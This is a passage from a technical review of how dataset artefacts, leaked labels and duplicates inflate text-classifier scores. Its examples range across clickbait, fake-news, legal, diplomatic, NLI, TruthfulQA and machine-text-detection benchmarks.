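This is probably because The Onion's joke depends on sounding like a newspaper. Its writers describe an absurd or painfully obvious event in the flat tone of a news report, so the words that mark a BuzzFeed headline, such as "you" and "literally", are of little help. HuffPost is not especially formal, and Potthast and colleagues list it among publishers with a reputation for clickbait, so a chatty headline could even point to the serious class. An Onion headline is often sarcastic because the event it reports would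 not be news or could not have happened, and its individual words may be ordinary.

If one publisher copies another's style well enough to raise the overlap r (defined in the previous section) from 0.7 to 0.9, the upper bound on the best classifier's error for a short text of ten independent words rises from about 1.4% to about 17%. Copying leaves fewer differences in wording, but The Onion still has habits of its own, such as the stock phrase "area man", so word counts should do much better than chance.

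ChatGPT did worse than the trained detector. *Semantic Web and Creative AI* reports a test in which ChatGPT was given 100 headlines from the dataset and asked which were sarcastic. It was right about 43 of the 50 serious headlines but only 28 of the 50 sarcastic ones, or 71% overall. The paper concludes that models trained for the task are better at detecting sarcasm. Training on this dataset may instead teach a model to recognise The Onion, which ChatGPT had not been asked to do. The test can't distinguish these explanations, and it used a small sample and a chatbot from 2023.

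### Is style the task?

Unlike sarcasm and fake news, clickbait is partly defined by how a headline is written. A program that detects "you won't believe" therefore does what its developers wanted, even though BuzzFeed uses the phrase more than Wikinews. Potthast and colleagues write that clickbait is "more a matter of teaser style rather than teaser topic". In *An Interpretable Benchmark for Clickbait Detection and Tactic Attribution*, Nofar, Portal and colleagues (2025) go further and treat clickbait as a set of writing tactics, such as exaggeration and emotional triggers. They made their clickbait examples by applying these tactics to real news headlines.

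Anđelić and colleagues found that determiners (words such as "this" and "which") were 2.3 times as frequent in Croatian clickbait as in other Croatian headlines, and pronouns were 1.9 times as frequent. Chakraborty and colleagues had found the same tendency in English. The Croatian headlines came from 30 sites and annotators judged each headline separately, so the pattern can't simply be the house style of a few publishers.

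Chakraborty and colleagues also tested their extension outside the dataset. For a month, 37 people used it while browsing, and it correctly classified about 97% of headlines on CNN, 95% in the *New York Times* and 92% on HuffPost, none of which had supplied training data. These figures are probably too high, because users had to report the mistakes and were unlikely to report every one. Even counting only reported mistakes, about one in six of the *New York Times* headlines that the extension flagged was not clickbait. Still, a program that had only learned to recognise five websites should have done much worse.

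Style doesn't always show whether a headline is clickbait. Mordecki and colleagues define clickbait as deliberately leaving out information to make readers curious, and they give two headlines that look almost the same. In one, a golfer tested positive for coronavirus during a tournament in June 2020. They don't count it as clickbait, because the news was that there had been a case at all. In the other, a Real Madrid player tested positive before a match that November. By then matches went ahead despite positive tests, so readers wanted to know which player it was, and the headline left that out. Counting pronouns or exclamation marks can't separate the two. A direct question to the reader isn't always clickbait under this definition either, since the headline may answer it.

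Topic is a further problem, even under the stylistic definition. Rony and colleagues applied their 98.3% model to 1.67 million Facebook posts from 153 media organisations. It flagged 62% of posts from entertainment and lifestyle broadcasters, such as HGTV, and 22% of those from news broadcasters. It also flagged a slightly smaller share of posts from outlets known for clickbait (46%) than from mainstream broadcasters as a whole (48%). Lifestyle channels may really write that much clickbait, or the model may be responding to their topics, since it was trained on data in which dogs and photos belong to one class and earthquakes and courts to the other. Nobody labelled the Facebook posts, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

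A reasonable test of a cue is whether it would still predict clickbait among headlines from a single publisher on a single subject. "You won't believe" probably would, but "earthquake" would not. Contractions are harder to judge. They are part of clickbait's often conversational style, but their near-absence from Wikinews may be due as much to its style guide as to its contributors' restraint. The 32,000-headline dataset can't settle such cases because no publisher in it has headlines in both classes.

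How much this matters depends on how the program will be used. A filter for a feed that mixes BuzzFeed quizzes with agency reports could work quite well using only style and topic. An editor who wants to find the clickbait in one newspaper needs a program that can tell apart headlines with the same house style, and a score of 98% on the publisher-labelled data is very little evidence that a program can do this.

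## Leaked labels and repeated texts: the ISOT fake-news corpus and other cases

In the clickbait data, the publisher gives away the label only through style and subject. Verma's fake-news articles also came from separate publishers, but a data field that matches the label exactly, the name of the news agency, and thousands of repeated articles give the label away more directly. These leaks are easy to find and delete, so researchers can measure how much of a near-perfect score depends on them.

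The ISOT corpus is named after the research lab at the University of Victoria that built it. Its 21,417 genuine articles come from Reuters, and its 23,481 fake ones come from websites that fact-checking organisations had flagged. It is one of the standard datasets in the field. In a literature review for *An Investigation into the Generalisability of Fake News Detection Models*, Hoy (2024) found 40 studies that used it.

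### Three leaks in one corpus

The Kaggle copy of ISOT lists a subject for each article. Every genuine article has the subject "politicsNews" or "worldnews", and every fake one has one of six others, such as "News" or "left-news". Verma trained a model on this field alone, and it got an F1 of 1.000. Researchers call this test a partial-input baseline, because the model gets only a part of the input that should not be enough to solve the task. If a study leaves the subject field in its input, its score doesn't measure how well the model classifies articles from their text.

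The agency's name is nearly as informative. Reuters articles usually open with a place and the agency's name in brackets, so the name appears in 99.2% of the genuine articles and almost none of the fake ones. The rule "genuine if it contains '(Reuters)'" would correctly classify 99.6% of the corpus, with an F1 of 0.996. Verma's logistic regression on the uncleaned text did slightly worse, at 0.9935.

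This probably also explains why Hoy's decision tree, using word counts, was right 99% of the time on ISOT but only 79% and 89% of the time on two other collections of political news. A decision tree classifies a text through a series of simple tests, such as whether a certain word occurs. "Reuters" was among the 20 most common words in Hoy's copy of ISOT, so the tree could classify almost every article with its first test.

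The corpus also contains 6,251 duplicate articles, 6,026 of them fake. If you split the corpus at random without removing them, 1,739 of the 8,978 test articles (19.37%) also appear word for word in the training set. The true overlap is probably higher, because Verma counted only exact copies, not lightly edited ones.

The table shows what happened to logistic regression when Verma removed the leaks.

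| Input | F1 |
|---|---|
| Subject field only | 1.0000 |
| Article text, uncleaned | 0.9935 |
| Article text without duplicates | 0.9865 |
| Article text without the agency's name | 0.9886 |
| Article text without either | 0.9814 |

Cleaning the text lowered the score by only 1.2 points. The leaks did matter, since the gap to a perfect score almost tripled, from 0.0065 to 0.0186. But a score of 0.98 is still far too high for a program that cannot check facts.

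Removing the duplicates lowered F1 by only 0.7 points, so the model would have classified most of the repeated articles correctly even if they had not been in the training data. Verma therefore overstates the effect in writing that roughly a fifth of the uncleaned test score reflects memorised articles.

### What remained after cleaning

Several experiments on the cleaned text suggest that the remaining evidence was plentiful and easy to learn. Titles alone gave an F1 of 0.9265. A vocabulary of 5,000 words and word pairs gave 0.9835, slightly better than the full 175,406. The model reached 0.933 with 543 training articles, 2% of the usual number, but only 0.680 with 135. As a check on the software, Verma shuffled the labels at random, and the ROC-AUC fell to 0.497, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

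A model can learn quickly without using artefacts. A few hundred headlines would probably also be enough to separate sport from politics, using words that reflect the topic. Judging whether the patterns are artefacts requires looking at the words themselves.

When Verma deleted the strongest words, F1 fell only gradually, to 0.976 without the top 10, 0.960 without the top 100 and 0.926 without the top 1,000. The first words deleted included "said", "video", "image", "featured", "watch", "getty" and the names of several weekdays. Agency reports typically use "said" to attribute statements and weekdays to date events. "Featured image" and "Getty" (a photo agency) are left over from how websites present and credit pictures. None of these words has anything to do with whether a story is true. The list also includes "Obama", "Hillary" and "minister", so the model was using differences in subject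 as well as house style.

Hoy got a similar result without using individual words as features. A random forest using 34 measurements, such as the number of commas, the share of pronouns and the average sentence length, classified 96% of ISOT articles correctly. Filtering out specific words would not remove differences of this kind.

### New subjects and later dates

When the corpus is split at random, the test set shares all of these habits with the training set, so Verma split it by subject instead. The training set had Reuters's political news and fake articles from three of the six subjects, and the test set had Reuters's world news and fake articles from the other three. With this split, the best linear model's F1 fell from 0.9905 to 0.8067.

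Part of this drop comes from a change in class balance. Fake articles made up 46.1% of the random test part but only 11.9% of this one. When fakes are rare, wrongly flagging even a small share of the genuine articles can produce many false alarms relative to correct detections, which lowers precision and therefore F1.

The model's error rates also got worse. On the random split, it caught 98.8% of the fake articles and wrongly flagged 0.6% of the genuine ones. On the new subjects it caught 95.0% and wrongly flagged about 5.5%. F1 depends only on these two rates and the share of fakes, so the effects can be calculated separately:

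| | 46.1% of articles are fake | 11.9% of articles are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates from the random split | 0.990 | 0.973 |
| Error rates on new subjects | 0.943 | 0.807 |

Verma got the 0.943 by randomly removing genuine test articles to restore the original class balance, and attributes most of the drop to class balance and a badly placed threshold. The 0.973 complicates this explanation, because with the original error rates, the rarity of fakes alone would have lowered the score by less than two points. Most of the drop comes from the combination of nearly ten times as many false alarms per genuine article and more than seven genuine articles for each fake.

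The best possible threshold would have raised F1 on the new subjects to 0.889, but finding it requires labelled articles on those subjects, which a developer may not have.

Verma also reports average precision, which does not depend on a threshold. To calculate it, you sort the articles from most to least suspicious and average the precision at each fake article in the list. It fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475. Average precision is affected by class balance, since a random ranking would score about 0.46 on the first test and 0.12 on the second, so Verma isn't quite right to treat the whole drop as a genuine loss.

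Another of Verma's tests, in which the model trained on earlier articles and classified the latest ones, had almost the same share of fakes, 11.3%. The model's average precision there was 0.9964, almost five points higher than on the new subjects. The rarity of fakes can't explain that difference, so the model did get worse at ranking articles on unfamiliar subjects.

The test by date revealed almost no problem, though researchers often recommend testing on later texts because it resembles real use more closely. Once Verma had restored the original class balance, F1 was 0.9914, no lower than on the random split. The shortcut kept working because the house styles in ISOT hardly changed over the two years or so that the test covered.

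The genuine articles in the test by subject still came from Reuters, so a model could still benefit from using the agency's style as a cue. A stricter test would use a source-disjoint split, in which no publisher appears in both the training and test parts. Verma couldn't make one because the dataset doesn't say which website each fake article came from. Articles on different subjects were also collected at different times and in different ways, so topic alone may not explain the drop in performance.

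### The stronger model that lost more

Word counts capture little of an article's meaning, which could explain why they fail on new subjects. Verma tested this by training DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, on the same articles. The table gives average precision and F1 at the original class balance.

| Test | Linear model: F1 | DistilBERT: F1 | Linear model: average precision | DistilBERT: average precision |
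|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.991 | 0.999 | 0.9995 | 1.0000 |
| New subjects | 0.943 | 0.689 | 0.9475 | 0.8711 |
| Later dates | 0.991 | 0.999 | 0.9964 | 0.9999 |

On the new subjects, DistilBERT labelled most articles fake. It caught 99.9% of the fakes but also flagged about 77% of the genuine articles, and at the actual class balance its F1 was only 0.26. Verma repeated the experiment with five random starting points. The results varied a good deal, but even the best average precision (0.923) was below the linear model's, so bad luck in training doesn't explain DistilBERT's weaker performance.

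Verma attributes this to DistilBERT learning the differences between the sources more precisely. Nothing in the training data favours a rule about truth over an easier rule about publishers, so training does not push even a more capable model towards the rule about truth. Every extra detail about the sources helps on the random split, where DistilBERT scores best, but some of those details no longer apply to new subjects.

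This is only a partial explanation, because the genuine test articles also came from Reuters, and a model that had learned only the agency's style should have recognised them. DistilBERT may have learned something narrower, such as how Reuters writes about politics, and so failed to recognise its world news. The linear model relied partly on words like "said" and "Wednesday", which Reuters uses whatever the subject. Verma did not test this possibility. DistilBERT's input also included punctuation and digits, which the linear model's did not. Verma considers this an advantage for DistilBERT, but it may also have given the model more shortcuts to learn.

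DistilBERT's F1 of 0.9995 on the development part didn't reveal the problem, because those articles came from the same subjects as the training articles. Someone choosing between the two models by their development scores or by the random test would have picked DistilBERT, which was much worse on unfamiliar subjects. The experiment covers only one transformer with standard settings, so it doesn't show that every large model would fail like this.

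### Tests on other collections

To test the ISOT models on entirely different sources, Verma used 1,267 claims from LIAR, a set of short political claims rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and merged the six ratings into "fake" and "real". ROC-AUC was 0.54 for logistic regression, 0.56 for the best linear model and 0.57 for DistilBERT, compared with 0.5 for guessing. None of the models was as accurate as always answering "real", which is right 56% of the time.

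The models couldn't judge these claims, but Verma acknowledges that the test changes both the sources and the kind of text, from articles averaging 415 words to claims averaging 18. A claim that short has little room for evidence or style. Verma points out that every claim contained at least one word from the ISOT vocabulary, but a single shared word gives a model little information.

In *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*, Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026) trained BERT on ISOT articles and tested it on articles from two other collections, FakeNewsNet and one from a Kaggle competition. The macro-F1 was 0.999 on ISOT, 0.354 on the Kaggle articles and 0.224 on FakeNewsNet. About three quarters of FakeNewsNet is genuine, so labelling every article fake would score about 0.20. BERT therefore seems to have labelled nearly every article there as fake, much as DistilBERT did with Reuters's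 world news.

FakeNewsNet consists mostly of entertainment news, so the Kaggle articles, which are mainly political like ISOT's, are the fairer test. The right baseline there is 0.631, which is all BERT scored on the Kaggle test articles when Kishi and colleagues trained it on the collection's own training articles. Training on ISOT instead lowered the score by about 28 points, rather than the 65 points obtained by comparing with 0.999.

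Hoy found similar results with other methods. Models trained on ISOT averaged between 43% and 59% accuracy on three other collections, which Hoy chose because they also cover the 2016 US presidential election. All three contain equal or nearly equal numbers of genuine and fake articles, so guessing would give about 50%.

Transfer in the other direction worked much better. Kishi and colleagues trained BERT on about 408,000 articles from NELA-GT-2019, which labels articles by the reliability of their publisher. Without any training on ISOT, the model scored 0.961 on it, compared with 0.671 on the Kaggle articles and 0.600 on FakeNewsNet. Some publishers may appear in both NELA-GT-2019 and ISOT, or the contrast between a news agency and ISOT's fake-news sites may be so strong that a model can learn it from almost any dataset.

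### Court decisions that name their own category

ISOT's subject field came with the articles, and many datasets get their labels the same way. Courts, for example, publish each decision with its court type and document form, so nobody has to read the decisions to label them. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) built a benchmark from such records in five European countries and then checked whether the decisions already contained the labels.

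The check was a simple keyword search that looked for the names of the possible labels in the first 1,500 characters of a decision and returned the longest one it found. If it found none, it returned the most common label. Ovcharov compared the search with language models that had received instructions but no training examples, then replaced the label names in the decisions with a neutral marker and ran the models again.

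| Task | Always the most common label | Keyword search | Seven language models | Median change without label names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch decisions: form | 50% | 96% | 99–100% | −15.6 points |
| French decisions: type of court | 33% | 84% | 99–100% | −1.1 points |
| Polish decisions: form | 33% | 66% | 67–74% | −8.3 points |
| Dutch decisions: type of court | 17% | 17% | 82–97% | not tested |

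The last column includes two more models, both from Anthropic. The Dutch task on form is to tell a court's judgment from an opinion by the Procurator General, a legal adviser to the supreme court. Opinions carry a line that says "Conclusie", the Dutch word for them. Without the label names, the keyword search fell to 51%, and one model, Qwen3 32B, fell from 99.8% to 52.3%. Claude Sonnet 5 lost only 0.1 points. Ovcharov found that the models that still did well were using the name of the Procurator General's office, which also appears at the top of the document. Since every opinion comes from that office, the task is largely to identify the institution, and Claude Sonnet 5's smaller loss did not come from understanding more law.

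A model does not always use a leaked label. The French decisions name the court so often that the keyword search was right 84% of the time, yet the typical model lost only about one point when the names were removed. Similar scores also do not show that a model works like the keyword search. On the Polish task, the models barely beat the search at first, but without the names the search fell to 33% while the nine models stayed between 57% and 71%.

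In the Dutch task on type of court, the search found no label names and did no better than always giving the most common answer, but the models still scored between 82% and 97%. A high score therefore does not by itself show that the label's name is in the text. A failed search also does not rule out other giveaways, because it can only find the names it looks for.

The leak also hid differences between models by pushing their scores close to the maximum, a ceiling effect. On the Dutch task on form, the best and worst of the nine models were 0.6 points apart with the label names and 47.6 points apart without them.

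Whether the headings count as label leakage depends on the intended use. A program that files new court decisions would see the same headings and should use them. They are a problem only if someone takes the score as a measure of legal understanding. The Lithuanian decisions had a clearer leak. Their source website had added a header listing the type of case, and removing it lowered the keyword search's score for identifying the court type from 75% to 49%.

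### Markings in diplomatic cables

In use, a program that decides how sensitive a document is would receive documents without official markings, because its job is to help assign them. Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, found such markings throughout a collection of US diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks. Some paragraphs began with a code such as "(C)" for confidential, some cables stated their classification in a sentence, and others carried notices restricting their distribution.

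TF-IDF with logistic regression correctly classified 99.0% of the raw cables, but only 86.3% of 16,000 cables without the markings. BERT reached 89.1% on the cleaned cables, 2.8 points higher. It could not have led by that much on the raw cables, where the simple model was already within one point of the maximum.

Cleaning appears to have lowered the score by about 13 points, compared with 1.2 for the ISOT articles. The drop is probably larger because all the cables come from one institution. Sensitive and non-sensitive cables share the same general style, so a classifier has fewer other differences to use once the markings are gone. However, Zainab and colleagues adjusted the numbers in each class when they selected the 16,000 cables, so some of the drop may come from the selection.

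The classes remain obviously different in length, with a median of 276 words for sensitive cables and 64 for non-sensitive ones. Zainab and colleagues report that a model using only length did substantially worse than the others, but they give no score for it. Any cut-off between the two medians would classify at least half of each class correctly, so length could still contribute to the 86%.

An older example is 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from online discussion groups in the 1990s. The task is to identify the group each message came from. The original messages include headers with details such as the sender's address and organisation, and many end with a personal signature. A word-count model can therefore learn who posts in a group instead of what the group discusses. For this reason, the scikit-learn library can optionally remove headers, signatures and quoted replies.

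### Test texts that also occur in training

Duplicates had little effect on the ISOT scores because a linear model doesn't store articles. They matter far more to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new text the label of the most similar training texts. If the training texts include a copy of the new text, the classifier finds it and uses its label.

This happened to a classifier that attracted a lot of attention in 2023. It measured the similarity of two texts with gzip, a file-compression program. Two texts with many words in common take up less space when compressed together, because gzip stores the repeated parts in a shorter form. The method needed no training and appeared to beat BERT on several datasets.

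One of them was DengueFilipino, a set of short Filipino texts in five classes. An early version of the gzip paper, *Less is More* (2022), lists 4,015 training texts and 500 test texts. But in *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification*, Opitz (2023) found that the training and test texts in the gzip experiments appeared to be identical. The cause was a bug in the software that loaded the dataset. The user selfhwa opened a discussion, *Test data split maybe wrong?*, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and a maintainer confirmed the bug and fixed it.

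The gzip paper also scored ties in the classifier's favour. The classifier found the two most similar training texts, and if their labels differed, the paper counted the answer as correct when either label was right. This gave an accuracy of 99.8% on DengueFilipino. When Opitz chose between the two labels at random instead, accuracy fell to 85.1%.

These two figures give a rough idea of how the method would have done without the duplicates. Choosing at random gives the average of the highest possible score, which counts every such tie as correct, and the lowest, which counts every one as wrong. The lowest score is therefore 2 × 85.1 − 99.8 = 70.4%, which is how often both neighbours had the correct label. The first neighbour was nearly always the text's own copy, so the second, usually a different text, must have had the correct label about 70% of the time.

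BERT scored 97.9% on the same data, and TF-IDF with a linear classifier scored 99.1%. These scores measure little more than how well each method reproduces labels it has already seen, so BERT's slightly lower score is not evidence that it is the worse classifier.

The generous treatment of ties weakened the paper's wider conclusion more than the duplicates did. With it, gzip beat BERT on three collections of news in Kinyarwanda, Kirundi and Swahili, scoring between 89% and 93%. With random tie-breaking, gzip scored between 81% and 84%, and BERT beat it on all three. Opitz's TF-IDF classifier did better than both, with 89% to 90%. Comparing only gzip and BERT would not have shown that a simple word count was the strongest method on these datasets.

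Duplicates can also make a perfect score impossible. *Re-evaluating Word Mover's Distance* (2021) found repeated texts in several standard datasets, some of which appeared in both the training and test sets. Some documents in Ohsumed, a medical collection, originally had several labels, and an earlier study had entered a separate copy for each label. A classifier gives identical texts the same answer, so it can get at most one copy of each document right.

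A score is harder to interpret when a benchmark has both wrong labels and duplicates. *On Evaluation of Document Classification with RVL-CDIP* (Larson, Lim and Leach, 2023) estimates that 8.1% of the labels in RVL-CDIP, a widely used benchmark of scanned documents, are wrong. It also reports a large overlap between the training and test parts. If the test labels are wrong at that rate, a model that identified every document correctly would score only about 92%. A model could score higher by learning the mistakes. The overlap makes this easier, since a wrongly labelled training document may have a near-copy in the test part with the same wrong label.

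## How the people and models that write examples give the label away

The articles and court decisions in the previous section existed before anyone turned them into a dataset. Some benchmarks need texts that don't exist yet, such as a wrong answer to go with every right one, so the builder picks a label and asks a person or a language model to write an example that fits it. This can avoid the problem of separate publishers, since the same writers can supply every class. But writing something false is a different task from writing something true, and anyone who does either many times develops habits. When the habits differ by label, a program can predict the label from them.

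### Three sentences for each photo caption

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) is the best-known example. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. SNLI's premises are captions of Flickr photos. For each caption, a paid online worker wrote three hypotheses: one that was definitely true given the caption (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). This produced about 550,000 labelled pairs.

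The hypothesis should not reveal the label by itself. The label for "A dog is outside" should depend on the caption it is paired with, since it follows from a caption about a dog on a beach and contradicts one about a dog asleep in a kitchen. Two papers tested this with partial-input baselines, which are classifiers given only the hypotheses. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) used fastText, a simple classifier that treats a text as a collection of words and word pairs. It was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) used a neural network that processes words in order, which did only slightly better, at 69.0%.

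The words typical of each label reflect how the workers wrote the examples. They often wrote entailments by making the caption vaguer, so a dog became an "animal", a guitar became an "instrument" and an exact number became "some" or "at least". For neutral hypotheses, they added a plausible detail, such as "tall", "sad" or a reason for the action. For contradictions, they used "nobody" or "no", or described someone as "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity in a photo. "Cat" was also common in contradictions, probably because many of the photos showed dogs.

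Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the example in the instructions primed workers toward some of these habits. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the example gave "There are animals outdoors" as the entailment, a neutral hypothesis with puppies running "to catch a stick", and a contradiction with pets "sitting on a couch". "Animal" and "outdoors" became two of the words most typical of entailments.

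The 67% comes from many small differences, because individual words were strong cues but rare. All 52 occurrences of "Nobody" that Poliak and colleagues counted were in contradictions, but each of the five words most typical of contradictions appeared in at most 3.2% of them. Length also helped, since half of the neutral hypotheses had nine or more words, while 60% of entailments had seven or fewer.

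A score of 67% is far from the maximum, but the same cues can also raise the scores of models that see both sentences. Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test pairs into an easy part, which fastText had classified correctly from the hypothesis alone, and a hard part, which it had got wrong. The best of three models given both sentences classified 86.5% of all pairs correctly, 93.4% of the easy ones and 72.7% of the hard ones. The researchers conclude that such models rely heavily on artefacts. Some of the gap may have another cause, because a hypothesis with typical wording can also be a simple inference, such as "animal" from "dog".

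Poliak and colleagues ran their baseline on ten datasets, which allows a rough comparison of the ways datasets are made. It beat always guessing the most common label by 35 points on SNLI and by about 20 on MultiNLI, a later dataset for which workers also wrote hypotheses to order. In five other datasets, people had only labelled sentence pairs that already existed. The baseline did no better than the most common label on three of these and beat it by 5 to 7 points on the other two. This fits the idea that writing to order creates the cues, but two datasets written that way are too few to establish a rule, and Poliak and colleagues did not claim one.

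They also found a large gain, 21 points, on a dataset that software had assembled from existing annotations. Many of its hypotheses were about whether something was aware or sentient, and a model can predict without reading the premise that experts are sentient and a campaign isn't. That prediction relies on general knowledge about the world, so a partial-input baseline that beats guessing does not always indicate an artefact.

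### One writer, two tasks

In SNLI, different workers may have specialised in different kinds of sentence. That can't have happened in the Story Cloze task, where a program reads the first four sentences of a short story and chooses the sensible ending from two options. The same worker wrote both endings for each story, so differences between writers can't identify the right one. The task's builders had also tried nine simple methods, including some that used only surface features, and all scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

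Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, nevertheless found a difference. They trained a logistic regression on the length of each ending and short sequences of its words and characters, without the story. It classified 64.5% of single endings correctly. Given both endings of a story, it picked the right one 72.4% of the time, 2.3 points below the best system then available.

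Length contributed little, since right endings averaged 8.75 words and wrong ones 8.47. The wrong endings contained fewer pronouns and more negative words such as "hates". The writer, the story and the website were the same for both classes, so the difference most likely came from the instruction to write a right or a wrong ending.

### Language models with the same instructions

Builders now often use language models instead of paid workers to write examples. Models don't get tired or hurry to finish, so they might be less likely to fall into habits. Proebsting and Poliak (2024) tested this in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*. They gave three models the instructions that SNLI's workers had received and had them write new hypotheses for a third of the training captions. Proebsting and Poliak then trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone.

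| Who wrote the hypotheses | Naive Bayes accuracy | BERT accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI's workers | 64% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 86% |
| Llama 2 70B | 85% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 96% |

GPT-4's hypotheses gave the label away the most, although it was the strongest of the three models. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurred in more than 10,000 of its contradictions, or over a fifth of them if the three labels were about equally common. Mistral used "sitting on a bench" just as often. These are good contradictions for any one caption, since a woman hiking in the wilderness is not swimming in a pool. They give the label away only when a model reuses the same phrase for thousands of captions.

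Checking individual labels would not have revealed this. Proebsting and Poliak read 300 pairs from each dataset and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of the human ones.

The models' habits resembled the workers'. "Outdoors" indicated entailment in the output of all three models, and "sitting" and "couch" indicated contradiction in Mistral's. All of these words were in the example that came with the instructions, and language models tend to copy words from their prompts. A naive Bayes classifier trained on human-written hypotheses labeled 82% of GPT-4's hypotheses correctly, but only 64% of other human-written ones. GPT-4 seems to have shared many of the human writers' habits and followed them more consistently. These models date from 2023, and newer ones may vary their wording more, especially if told to.

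### Six surface features of an answer

TruthfulQA is a widely used test of whether language models repeat common misconceptions. In its two-choice version, each of 790 questions comes with one correct answer and one incorrect one. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, tried to separate the correct answers from the incorrect ones without the questions. Their classifier, a logistic regression, used six features:

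- the number of negative words, such as "no" and "not"
- whether the answer begins with a negation
- the share of hedging words, such as "probably"
- the number of words
- their average length
- the share of words that are distinct

The classifier labeled 68.9% of the answers correctly, with a ROC-AUC of 0.715. Its performance came mostly from negation. "No" appeared in 195 correct answers and 49 incorrect ones, and "nothing" appeared in 61 correct answers and no incorrect ones. Without the two negation features, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.592.

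Some of the negation in TruthfulQA comes from its subject matter, because when a question invites people to repeat a superstition, the correct answer is often that nothing happens. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the wording of answers in a general test of truthfulness should not reveal so much about which ones are true. Their objection matters most for someone who trains a model on TruthfulQA, because the model could learn the rule "negative answers are true", which would fail on other subjects.

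One test used 131 new questions about misconceptions. A language model wrote the false answers with negations, hedges and extra words, and the true ones as short, plain statements. The six-feature classifier, trained on TruthfulQA, chose the false answer every time, but the test's design almost guaranteed that result. A better test used nine classifiers built on language models' numerical representations of the answers, which contain information about meaning. Five of the nine chose the true answer less than half the time, and the worst scored 26.7%. On 131 naturally written pairs, all nine scored above 50%.

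A classifier that had learned nothing useful would be right about half the time, so scoring well below that requires a cue that now points to the wrong answer. Some of the false answers were contorted, such as "Nobody towered over Napoleon more than his own guards", and the odd phrasing may have contributed to the low scores. But eight of the nine classifiers did better after Namjoo and colleagues retrained them on a pruned TruthfulQA without the pairs that most reinforced the surface differences. The results concern classifiers trained on TruthfulQA's labels. A chatbot that answers the questions without such training has had less opportunity to learn the habits of the people who wrote the answers.

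The same six features did far better on HaluEval QA, which contains 10,000 pairs of correct and invented answers. They reached a ROC-AUC of 0.973 and an accuracy of 94.4%. The invented answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3, and without the length-related features the ROC-AUC was only 0.544. A program that only labels long answers as invented could therefore appear to detect invention, but it would reject correct answers written as full sentences. The flaw also affects another benchmark, HaluBench, which took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA.

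Namjoo and colleagues applied the features to twelve more datasets, some of which appear in this table. For natural language inference, they gave the classifier only the hypothesis.

| Dataset | Task | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | Spot invented answers | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | Spot invented medical answers | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | Choose the true answer | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | Natural language inference | 0.641 |
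| SNLI | Natural language inference | 0.591 |
| FEVER | Check claims against evidence | 0.578 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 0.509 |
| RTE | Natural language inference | 0.500 |

In MedHallu, the correct answers are conclusions from a set of questions about medical research, and a language model wrote the false ones. So the author changes with the label, as the publisher did in the clickbait data. The two kinds of answer also differ in length, since word count alone gave a ROC-AUC of 0.710.

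A dataset with a low score in the table may still contain words that give the label away. SNLI is near the bottom because the six features don't include "outdoors" or "sleeping", but word counts classify two thirds of its hypotheses correctly. The RTE result is also imprecise because it comes from only 277 texts.

Some dataset builders now check their own data this way. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) describes a set of model-written responses that range from cold to warm. A classifier using only seven surface features sorted 65.6% of them correctly into three classes, and one using only word count sorted 48.3% correctly. The warmest response was longer than the coldest in 79.5% of cases. Warm replies may naturally need more words than cold ones, so some of this difference could come from the task itself.

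### Line breaks in machine-written abstracts

A program that detects machine-written text is supposed to use differences in style between people and models, so only some of the cues in such a dataset are artefacts. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, tried to separate the artefacts from the differences in style in ten collections of scientific abstracts, paper introductions and peer reviews.

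They trained a logistic regression on 27 features, including sentence length, average word length and punctuation frequency, none of which identified a particular word. Macro-F1 ranged from 0.833 to 0.997. They then standardised the formatting of every text by replacing line breaks and multiple spaces with single spaces and converting curly quotation marks and long dashes to plain ones. The table shows six of the ten collections. The last two columns give the ROC-AUC for the four formatting features alone and the macro-F1 for TF-IDF with logistic regression.

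| Collection | 27 features | 27 features, standard formatting | Four formatting features | TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2024, arXiv abstracts | 0.997 | 0.729 | 0.997 | 0.880 |
| M4, arXiv abstracts | 0.995 | 0.746 | 0.996 | 0.917 |
| COLING-2025, arXiv abstracts | 0.951 | 0.752 | 0.943 | 0.916 |
| IDMGSP, introductions | 0.907 | 0.888 | 0.785 | 0.961 |
| GPABench2, computer science abstracts | 0.940 | 0.938 | 0.547 | 0.999 |
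| CHEAT, computer science abstracts | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.519 | 0.992 |

The first three collections contain abstracts from the preprint server arXiv, and the formatting of these abstracts almost gives away their labels. The human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files, with lines typically 76 characters long. The machine-written ones came straight from the models, mostly as unbroken blocks. In the SemEval-2024 collection, every human abstract contains a double space, but only 2.0% of the machine-written ones do. The rule "human if it contains a double space" is therefore about 99% accurate. COLING-2025's builders largely removed this difference but kept the line breaks, which appear in 90.6% of its human abstracts and 26.3% of its machine-written ones.

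TF-IDF could not use any of this because the software that splits a text into words discards spaces and line breaks. Its scores on the arXiv abstracts are therefore lower than those of a classifier that does not use the words at all.

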